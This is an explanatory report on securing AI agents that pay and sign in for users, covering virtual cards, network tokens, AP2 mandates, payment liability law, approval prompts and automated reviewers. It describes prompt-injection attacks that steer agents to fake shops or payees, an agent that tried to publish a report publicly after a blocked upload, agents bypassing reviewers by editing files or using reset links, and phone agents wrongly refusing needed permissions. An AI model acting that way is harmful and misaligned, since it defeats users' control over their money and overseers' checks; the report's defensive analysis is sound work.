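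## Paying without giving the agent the card number

A password manager can refuse to fill the railway password at rail-tickets.example because the password is tied to one site. A card number, however, has to work in any shop that accepts the card, including shops the user has never visited. At an unfamiliar checkout, the software can use the origin to identify who would receive the number, but not to determine whether that company should have it.

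1Password fills logins only on matching sites, but it fills card details even across frames from different origins, because card filling would otherwise fail at a large share of shops. The page can't hide or cover the alert that asks the user to confirm a card. The alert prevents silent theft, but the user still has to judge whether the shop is honest.

Better checks on where the card number goes can't solve this, so banks and card networks offer substitutes for it that limit what a thief could do.

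### Virtual cards

A virtual card is a card number that a bank or payment company issues without a plastic card, usually linked to the user's existing account. Depending on the issuer, the user can cap the amount, restrict the card to one merchant or have it stop working after one payment. The card has an ordinary number, expiry date and security code, so the checkout on rail.example can accept it without changes.

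The issuer checks the card's limits when the merchant requests the money. Neither the agent nor the web page takes part in that check, so a misled model can't get around it. If the card allows *n* payments of up to *L* each, a thief can take at most *n* × *L*. That is 62 euros for a single-use card capped at 62 euros, and 744 euros for a card that allows one such payment a month for a year.

Merchant limits are less reliable than amount limits. Some virtual cards lock to the first merchant that charges them, so if the agent pays a fake shop first, the card locks to that shop. The issuer also sees the merchant's name and identifier in the payment request, not the web address, and these may belong to a parent company or a payment company.

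With a cap of exactly 62 euros, a small booking fee would make the payment fail. Most people would allow a margin, and a dishonest seller could overcharge by that amount.

If the agent types the virtual card number, copies still end up in the chat, the tool call and the logs, but they can't be reused once a single-use card has been charged for the ticket. The form-filling tool would still recognise the card number and block it, and so would products that prohibit card entry. The user would then have to type the number, which exposes less than typing the real card number.

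### Tokens issued for one agent

Card networks already replace card numbers with payment tokens in phone wallets. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced tokens for AI agents.

Visa calls its system Visa Intelligent Commerce. According to Visa's developer guide, a user sets it up once for each card:

1. The user enters the card details in the agent company's app, which passes them to Visa.
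2. Visa issues a token for that agent. The company keeps a reference to the token and doesn't store the card number.
3. The user's bank may ask for proof of identity, such as a one-time code or approval in its app.
4. The user registers a passkey on their own device.

The company that runs the agent still handles the card number and security code once. The model doesn't need to see them if the user enters them in a proper form instead of the chat. The bank can e-mail its one-time code, which an agent with access to the mailbox could read, but the agent couldn't supply the passkey. Without a passkey, the company can't create purchase instructions for that user unless Visa has approved an exception.

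To buy something, the user approves an instruction with the passkey. The agent then retrieves payment credentials for one merchant and one amount, and can enter them in an ordinary web form. Visa compares the agent's request with the user's instruction, then the merchant's charge with the agent's request. If the railway tried to charge 89 euros on credentials issued for 62, the second comparison should fail.

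A thief who copied those credentials could only try to spend 62 euros at rail.example. Copying just the company's reference to the token would get the thief even less, because Visa checks the agent's signature before it releases credentials. A misled agent has a genuine signature, so only the limits in the user's instruction can stop it.

The merchant is much harder to compare than the amount, because the agent supplies one identifier for the merchant and the merchant's bank supplies another. Visa says a way of linking the two "must be available", but it also describes the product as still in development, so it's hard to know how well the merchant comparison works today.

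Users can also choose broader limits, including dollar limits, merchant categories and approval prompts, according to *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, an article from the payments news site PYMNTS. Limiting an agent to a merchant category protects the user less than limiting it to a named merchant, because a fraudulent ticket seller could well be in the same category as the railway.

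Mastercard's version, Agent Pay, uses what it calls agentic tokens, with controls on individual transactions. It also gives the merchant a record of what the user wanted, including the contents of the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts, which the merchant can use in a dispute. According to Mastercard, the user's limits apply to every payment, including recurring ones. Mastercard's public descriptions give less detail than Visa's about who compares what.

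### Signed purchase authorisations

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, produces a signed record of what the user agreed to, called a mandate. This differs from a virtual card or network token, which limits what the agent can spend. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, now has working groups developing AP2 into a standard.

Each purchase has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers the money. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, it names the payee, the amount and the card or account to charge, and the companies that handle the payment check it. According to UCP, the shopping protocol that AP2 works with, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

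The payment mandate also contains a hash of the basket that the merchant signed. Any change to the basket produces a different hash, so nobody can use the mandate to pay for something else.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the user to give approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. If the user is present, they approve the final basket and price there. If not, they sign an "open" mandate in advance that sets conditions for the purchase. The agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for one purchase, and the other companies involved check it against the user's conditions.

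The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a payment token only after the payment mandate passes its checks. A stolen closed mandate authorizes payment to only one seller for one basket, and a stolen open mandate can't be used without the agent's key.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that prompt injection can't be prevented and that every agent is a potential attacker. These assumptions are sensible, and they are why all the checks run in ordinary code.

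Two options in the specification weaken this design considerably. The agent's developer can sign mandates on the user's behalf if the companies checking them trust that developer. The signature then proves only that the developer vouches for the user's approval. One company can also take on several or all of the roles, so the company whose agent made a mistake might also be the one checking for it.

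### The 62-euro ticket under AP2

Suppose the traveller signs two open mandates at 11 p.m. and goes to bed. They allow one standard ticket to Lyon on 14 March, sold by rail.example, for at most 62 euros, and they expire in the morning. AP2 counts money in the smallest unit of the currency, so the limit is 6200 cents. The agent then tries to pay:

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
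| The right ticket from rail.example for 62 euros | Every check passes, and the credential provider releases a token |
| The same ticket from rail-tickets.example for 62 euros | The credential provider refuses, because the payee isn't on the user's list |
| The right ticket from rail.example for 89 euros | The credential provider refuses, because 8900 is more than 6200 |
| A ticket for the wrong day from rail.example for 62 euros | The payment mandate passes, but the railway should refuse, because the ticket isn't on the user's list |
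| The right ticket, but the basket changes after the agent signs | The railway refuses, because the hash no longer matches |

The railway also has to check that it is on the user's list of sellers, but a fake shop would skip that step. The credential provider's check would still protect the user, because the provider doesn't work for the shop.

The misled agent could instead name rail.example as the payee and send the token to the fake shop. AP2 requires the shop's payment processor to check that the token is for that purchase, but this works only if the processor is honest or the card network enforces the limit itself.

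The specification is also inconsistent about amounts. It defines the limit as a whole number in the smallest currency unit, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50 dollars, and another sets 20000 for a purchase of 199 dollars. A developer who followed the wrong example might read the traveller's limit of 6200 as euros rather than cents and allow a charge of up to 6,200 euros.

The agent might also try to pay twice. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate without a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But it leaves much of the responsibility for following this rule to the agent, which it also treats as a potential attacker. Credential providers and card networks may reject duplicates but don't have to, so the traveller could pay 124 euros for two tickets. A virtual card with a total limit of 62 euros would prevent this, so the two methods work well together.

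There is little independent evidence on how AP2 performs under attack. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports prompt injection attacks on a working prototype built for the study. The prototype probably used a version of AP2 earlier than 0.2. The paper describes the effect of such attacks on payment systems that rely on cryptographic signatures as largely untested.

### Approval for one amount and one payee

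The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. Customers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

For remote payments, the authentication must also apply to a specific amount and payee, which is known as dynamic linking. Under the technical rules in force since September 2019, the bank must show the customer both details and generate an authentication code that becomes invalid if either changes. AP2's *Glossary* includes the term, and the hash and payment details in a closed mandate serve much the same purpose.

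This is a useful precedent for agents because it requires agreement to the details as well as proof of identity. A per-call allowance limits a card number to one field on one site, but the site can still charge any amount. Showing the amount and payee in the same prompt would remove much of that risk, as long as the bank or card network enforces both.

The rule has exceptions. Banks can skip authentication for payments of up to 30 euros, within certain limits, and for larger ones they consider low-risk, so the 62-euro ticket might go through without it. The rule also generally doesn't apply to payments that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription.

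It's unclear how the rule applies when the user is asleep. An open mandate can set a price range and list several sellers, but the rule requires one amount and one payee. The closest existing arrangement lets a card customer approve an exact sum for the bank to block before the final price is known. The traveller's mandate names one seller and a maximum, so it might fit, but nobody seems to have tested this in court.

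A bank could also ask the user for approval when the agent tries to pay. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows this through 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for having online shoppers confirm a payment with their bank. An overnight purchase would then have to wait until the user approved it in the morning.

### Who bears the loss

If an agent makes a payment the user didn't want, the outcome depends largely on whether the law considers the payment unauthorised. Legislators wrote the rules on unauthorised payments with people who steal or borrow cards in mind.

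US federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, and the cardholder owes nothing if a thief orders online with only the card details. A user whose agent leaked the number to a thief would probably be protected. But a payment isn't unauthorised if whoever made it had the cardholder's authority. According to the official commentary on the rules, a cardholder who lends a card to a relative or co-worker has to pay even if that person exceeds their instructions, until the cardholder tells the issuer to stop accepting the card from them. If a court treated an agent like the co-worker, the user would have to pay for the 89-euro ticket.

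**US debit cards.** Regulation E has a similar exception for anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the card or code. If a thief uses only the card number, the consumer generally owes nothing as long as they report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement. After those 60 days, they can lose everything the thief takes until they report it. If the card itself is lost or stolen, the limit is 50 dollars for reports made within two business days and up to 500 dollars for later ones. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. But the money leaves the account straight away, so the consumer has to wait to get it back.

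Both sets of rules refer to a "person", which means a human or an organisation, and an AI model is neither. A court could focus on the company that runs the agent, or it could treat the agent as the user's own tool, in which case the user made the payment. US law recognises contracts made through "electronic agents", but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds, so it doesn't settle which view a court would take.

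In Europe, PSD2 normally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after the customer reports it. The customer may have to cover up to 50 euros of the loss if someone stole or misused the card, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, the customer owes nothing unless they committed fraud.

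In Europe, it is hard to say whether giving card or banking details to an agent counts as gross negligence. Customers have to take reasonable steps to protect the credentials their bank gives them. Sharing a banking password or one-time code seems much more likely to count as gross negligence than sharing a card number, which customers already give to online shops. A bank's terms might also prohibit sharing any of these with an agent.

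If the user approved 62 euros for rail.example in their banking app, the payment is authorised and the 50-euro limit doesn't apply. For some payments made through a merchant, customers have a separate right to ask for a refund within eight weeks if they hadn't approved an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably expect. This might help with a loosely worded open mandate. In November 2025, EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement to replace PSD2, so these details may change.

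In a dispute, a signed mandate could prove that the traveller never agreed to pay 89 euros, or that they did agree to the 62-euro ticket they now regret. AP2 describes how to verify the mandates as evidence but leaves the handling of disputes to others.

### The wrong ticket from the right seller

No token or mandate prevents an agent from buying the wrong thing from an approved seller within the spending limit. The agent could choose a non-refundable fare when a flexible one cost the same, or the 6 a.m. train when the traveller wanted the noon one. AP2 is designed only to limit the damage when prompt injection leads to a bad purchase.

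The same thing can happen without an attacker. Torre, who works at Visa, describes a case in PYMNTS's *Visa Says AI Can Shop* where an agent orders sneakers for a child and they arrive much too big and in the wrong colours. The buyer then needs a clear way to challenge the purchase.

EU consumers can usually return goods bought online, such as shoes, within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover passenger transport. If the railway sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered, the traveller would depend on the railway's own refund terms.

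A more detailed mandate helps somewhat. AP2 lets the user list acceptable items, each with a title and an identifier, but the agent writes the list and the merchant matches only the identifier. An agent misled before the user signs could put the identifier of a non-refundable fare next to the title "Standard ticket", and the user would probably notice only if the approval screen looked up the identifier independently. A traveller can leave the agent little room for error by specifying the train, class, fare type and date, but that is most of the work of buying the ticket.

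## What user approval can and cannot guarantee

A traveller who types "log in and buy the ticket" has allowed an agent to sign in and spend money, but hasn't said on which site. If the agent searches for trains to Lyon and lands on rail-tickets.example, it can follow the instruction exactly and still give the railway password to a stranger. Models often made this mistake on phishing pages when a user had told them to sign in.

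### What the user has agreed to at each stage

An agent's software can ask for agreement when the user sets the task, when the agent proposes a plan, when it reaches a site, and when it wants to enter a secret. On rail.example, these approvals cover very different things:

| What the user approves | What that settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The task: "log in and buy the ticket" | The user wants a ticket and expects a login | The site, the account, the card and the price |
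| A plan: open rail.example, sign in, choose the 62-euro ticket, pay | The site and the order of the steps | Anything the agent meets on the way, such as a higher price or a payment company's frame |
| The site: the agent may act on rail.example | Where the agent may click and type | Whether this task needs the password, and which box should get it |
| One entry: the railway password in this box | One secret, one box, one time | What the agent does after it has signed in |

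*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats plan previews and confirmations of single steps as separate forms of oversight, and recommends that developers decide explicitly which one applies to credentials. Otherwise the software may treat approval of the plan as approval to enter the password. Plan approval is also poorly suited to password entry, because the agent usually writes the plan before it has seen the login page.

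Several approvals can also add up to something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request that the file contains raw rows.

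On rail.example, the agent might add a yearly discount card to the basket and, ten steps later, ask for permission to pay. If the prompt mentioned only a payment to rail.example, it would look fine to the user.

### Who writes the prompt

Many approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, concludes that "Allow this action?" alone leaves users to guess. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. A browser agent's request to "type in field e5" would be just as unhelpful.

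More detail in an approval request helps only if it's true. If the model writes the description, a hostile page that the model has read can influence it. For *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), Irshad, Mughees and colleagues built a browser agent and 24 test scenarios, 13 of them attacks. In one attack, a button labelled "Save draft" sent 5,000 in an unnamed currency to a stranger.

Across several models, the attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without an approval prompt and in 72% when the prompt took its wording from the page's labels. In another version, the browser read the actual recipient and amount from the form and displayed them outside the page, where the site couldn't alter them. No attacks succeeded against that version, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

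The 0% comes from a test in which a program played the user and refused every request that the browser marked as high-risk, so it shows only that the browser's warnings caught the attacks that reached them. Irshad and colleagues say that a study with real people is still needed to measure how many would refuse.

For a password or card, the prompt needs four facts, and no single program can supply them all:

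| What the prompt shows | On rail.example | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | https://rail.example | The browser, from the frame that contains the box |
| Kind of secret | The railway password for this account | The credential broker, from its own record |
| Purpose | "Buy the ticket" | The agent's software, copied from the user's own message |
| Amount | At most 62 euros | The bank or wallet that will enforce the limit |

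The amount is the hardest detail to verify. In the test scenarios, the form contained it, so the browser could read it, but a normal card form contains the card number, expiry date and security code, while the price is only text on the page. If no bank or wallet enforces a limit, the approval prompt should present the 62 euros as the site's claim.

The model can still explain why it is requesting the password, as long as the prompt labels the explanation as the model's. Hossain and colleagues suggest quoting the user's original restriction word for word, since people forget what they asked for. The quote would have helped with the discount card if the prompt had also listed the items in the basket.

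The prompt also has to appear before the agent types anything. Irshad and colleagues check the form just before the agent submits it, which works for a bank transfer but is too late for a password.

### How people answer prompts

Makers of phones and browsers had this problem long before agents. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2010 showing that people accept consent dialogs out of habit if the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate, and from 2012 showing that few people noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. A 2013 study found that how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

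The design of the approval prompt also matters when the request comes from an agent. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. When the prompt presented the same facts as a single statement of the consequences, people approved 24.2%.

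The last improvement is uncertain, because the statistical range includes no effect. People also took longer with the better prompts. The median time was 33 seconds for the statement of consequences and 16 seconds for the conventional prompt. They approved slightly fewer legitimate requests too (85.8%, down from 91.7%).

In a study where judging requests was their only job, people approved about one unsafe request in four, even with the best prompt. Outside a laboratory, people are usually trying to get something else done. For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, the agent inflated a competitor's price to steer the user towards a particular travel company.

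Only 8.6% of people who saw a single notice at the start spotted anything wrong. That rose to 20.0% with a reminder next to every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is rough. People with technical expertise did no better than the others, and slightly worse in most comparisons.

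Users are less likely to refuse a dangerous request after they have seen many approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

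Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single requests. But they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so a rejection doesn't mean they spotted a danger.

Frequent approval is also weak evidence of what people want. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) sometimes kept approving out of fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that took those approvals as a sign of trust in a site would be mistaken.

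Users could instead set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who don't work in the software industry, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or buying a $25 lounge pass.

People who had to approve each of the 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In another group, a model screened the actions first and passed 10 to the user, including all seven that went too far, and people blocked 53.9% of those seven. The last group wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40%.

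People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, so the rules themselves weren't the main problem. Yan's design can't show why they approved more than the other groups. Some may have wanted the insurance, and nobody was spending their own money.

### An illustration: reading one prompt in five

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 people in which three said they read consent prompts carefully and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away. These self-reports don't measure how often people actually read prompts, but they are a reasonable starting point for an example.

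Suppose a user reads one prompt in five, and an agent shows 30 prompts while buying a ticket. One of them asks to enter the user's password on a page where the user wouldn't want it entered. There is a four in five chance that the user approves that prompt without reading it.

Users who read a prompt may still approve a bad request. If they refuse 76% of the time, as with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, and have a 20% chance of reading the prompt, the chance of stopping the request is 0.2 × 0.76, or about 15%. If the software asked only about the password and the card, and the user read both prompts, the chance would be 76%.

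The shorter list would also take less time. Thirty prompts at 16 seconds each take eight minutes, while two detailed prompts at 33 seconds each take about one minute.

The example assumes that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts, and the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session but still missed most of the dangerous commands. In Yan's study, people who saw 10 prompts didn't block more than people who saw 18. Cutting the number of prompts is probably necessary, but it won't make people read carefully by itself. The software also has to show people the facts they need to recognise a bad request.

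### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer, like the one in Claude in Chrome, is a model that checks each action in place of the user. Anthropic's coding agent uses one in its auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

The reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%) of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, and it did equally well late in a session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it missed. Including those 6 would raise the total to 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing in this test.

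Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so they may have done different kinds of work in each. The sessions were also graded by a model.

How many bad actions a reviewer misses depends a great deal on the test:

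| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Share of bad actions it missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks with Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the testers' sessions | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 7% and 11% come from Anthropic's August article. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports the 17%, an earlier Anthropic figure, and also reports that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The 81% comes from an outside stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* That test probably used a version from before the August improvements.

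Many of the reviewer's misses in the stress test happened because the agent made changes by editing files, which the reviewer didn't check. A browser agent can similarly bypass a check, for example by typing through a script. The reviewer can also misjudge the actions it does check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear or when it has too little information about the environment.

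It is often unclear whether the user wants the agent to enter a password. A dangerous shell command usually looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, but a request to enter the railway password at https://rail.example looks normal. It's wrong only if the user wanted to compare prices without signing in, which the user knows and the reviewer has to guess.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios with hostile instructions ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the reviewer, only 0.09% succeeded on average. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so these tests don't settle how much protection the reviewer adds.

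Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test left out the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its own browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

An agent that is refused permission may also look for another way to do the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes this as how agents normally work, and Anthropic considers it an advantage when the alternative is safer. In one of Anthropic's cases, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the reviewer stopped it. An agent that isn't allowed to enter a password might request a reset link and read it in the user's e-mail. The refusal therefore has to cover every way of signing in to the account.

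For secrets, the safest arrangement lets the reviewer block an entry or pass it to the user, but never approve it in the user's place. Similarly, Anthropic's coding reviewer never approves sending secrets to outside parties, and Claude in Chrome asks before entering sensitive information even when automatic approval is on. Users seem to want such a limit. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants would use automatic approval only for low-stakes tasks.

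### When nobody is there to answer

A traveller who has gone to bed can't answer an approval prompt. BestHub's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals* reports that when Claude Code runs without a user present, the run ends if its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. This is the right behaviour for a password, because silence should never count as approval, even if the traveller misses the 62-euro fare.

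Users could decide in advance instead, but Yan's participants mostly declined to, and only 10 of their 140 rules were "allow". Permission for one purchase, such as a card limited to 62 euros, is a smaller commitment than a general rule about spending.

Letting the agent answer permission prompts is worse than leaving them to the user. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied phone agents that answer permission pop-ups themselves. When the researchers told the agents to check whether the task required the permission, the agents granted far fewer unnecessary permissions, but two of the models also refused more necessary ones. A more detailed instruction nearly eliminated the unnecessary grants but also led the agents to refuse many permissions that the task needed.

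Most published studies seem to cover people who supervise their own agents, so there is little evidence about agents that companies run for their customers. If a travel agency's agent books trains for hundreds of customers and an employee approves its requests, the employee can confirm that the agency wants to make a booking, but can't know whether a particular customer agreed to sign in to a railway account or pay an extra fee.

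Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after 50 prompts, and the employee is also likely to see far more than that in a day. The customer should approve the use of their own password or card, preferably in their own password manager or banking app. Where possible, the agency should book through its own account and never hold the customer's password.

The user can also expose private details about people who aren't part of the conversation. In the study by Cheong and colleagues, one browser extension disclosed on average 96.3% of the private details it could reach about other people when it completed a travel booking. These people had never used the site or agreed to share anything with it.

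A traveller can approve a form that sends a companion's phone number without the companion's agreement. The prompt could at least name the person whose details the agent is about to enter. If a password or card belongs to someone else, such as an employer or a parent, the owner should approve its use. A bank often sends its confirmation request to the cardholder's phone, so that check may already reach the right person.

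### Do prompts mainly shift the blame?

Approval prompts may protect vendors more than users. A vendor can build an agent that misleading pages can steer, then point out that the user pressed "Allow". That click may count against the user in a payment dispute. Anthropic writes that frequent prompts place "the review burden on users", although it was promoting a replacement for such prompts.

The measurements support much of this criticism. Of the 35 people in Yan's group with standing rules, 33 approved at least one action that went beyond the task. A mistake this common is better explained by the design than by individual carelessness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 80 reports of users who had approved everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

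Removing prompts altogether would still be a mistake, because some questions need the user's answer. Software can check that a page belongs to rail.example and that the password is the right one for it, but only the traveller knows whether they want to sign in tonight or whether 62 euros is too much for this trip.

A fair prompt asks what the user wants and leaves technical checks to the software. If rail-tickets.example requests the password saved for the railway's own site, the software should refuse without asking, because a prompt would only give the user a chance to make a mistake and be blamed for it. Refusing a request should be as easy as allowing it, and shouldn't end the task if the user could type the password themselves.

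When an agent pays by card at an unfamiliar shop, the software and the user may both be unable to tell whether the shop is honest. Approving the payment then means accepting a risk the user can't assess, so a cap on the amount protects them better than an approval prompt.
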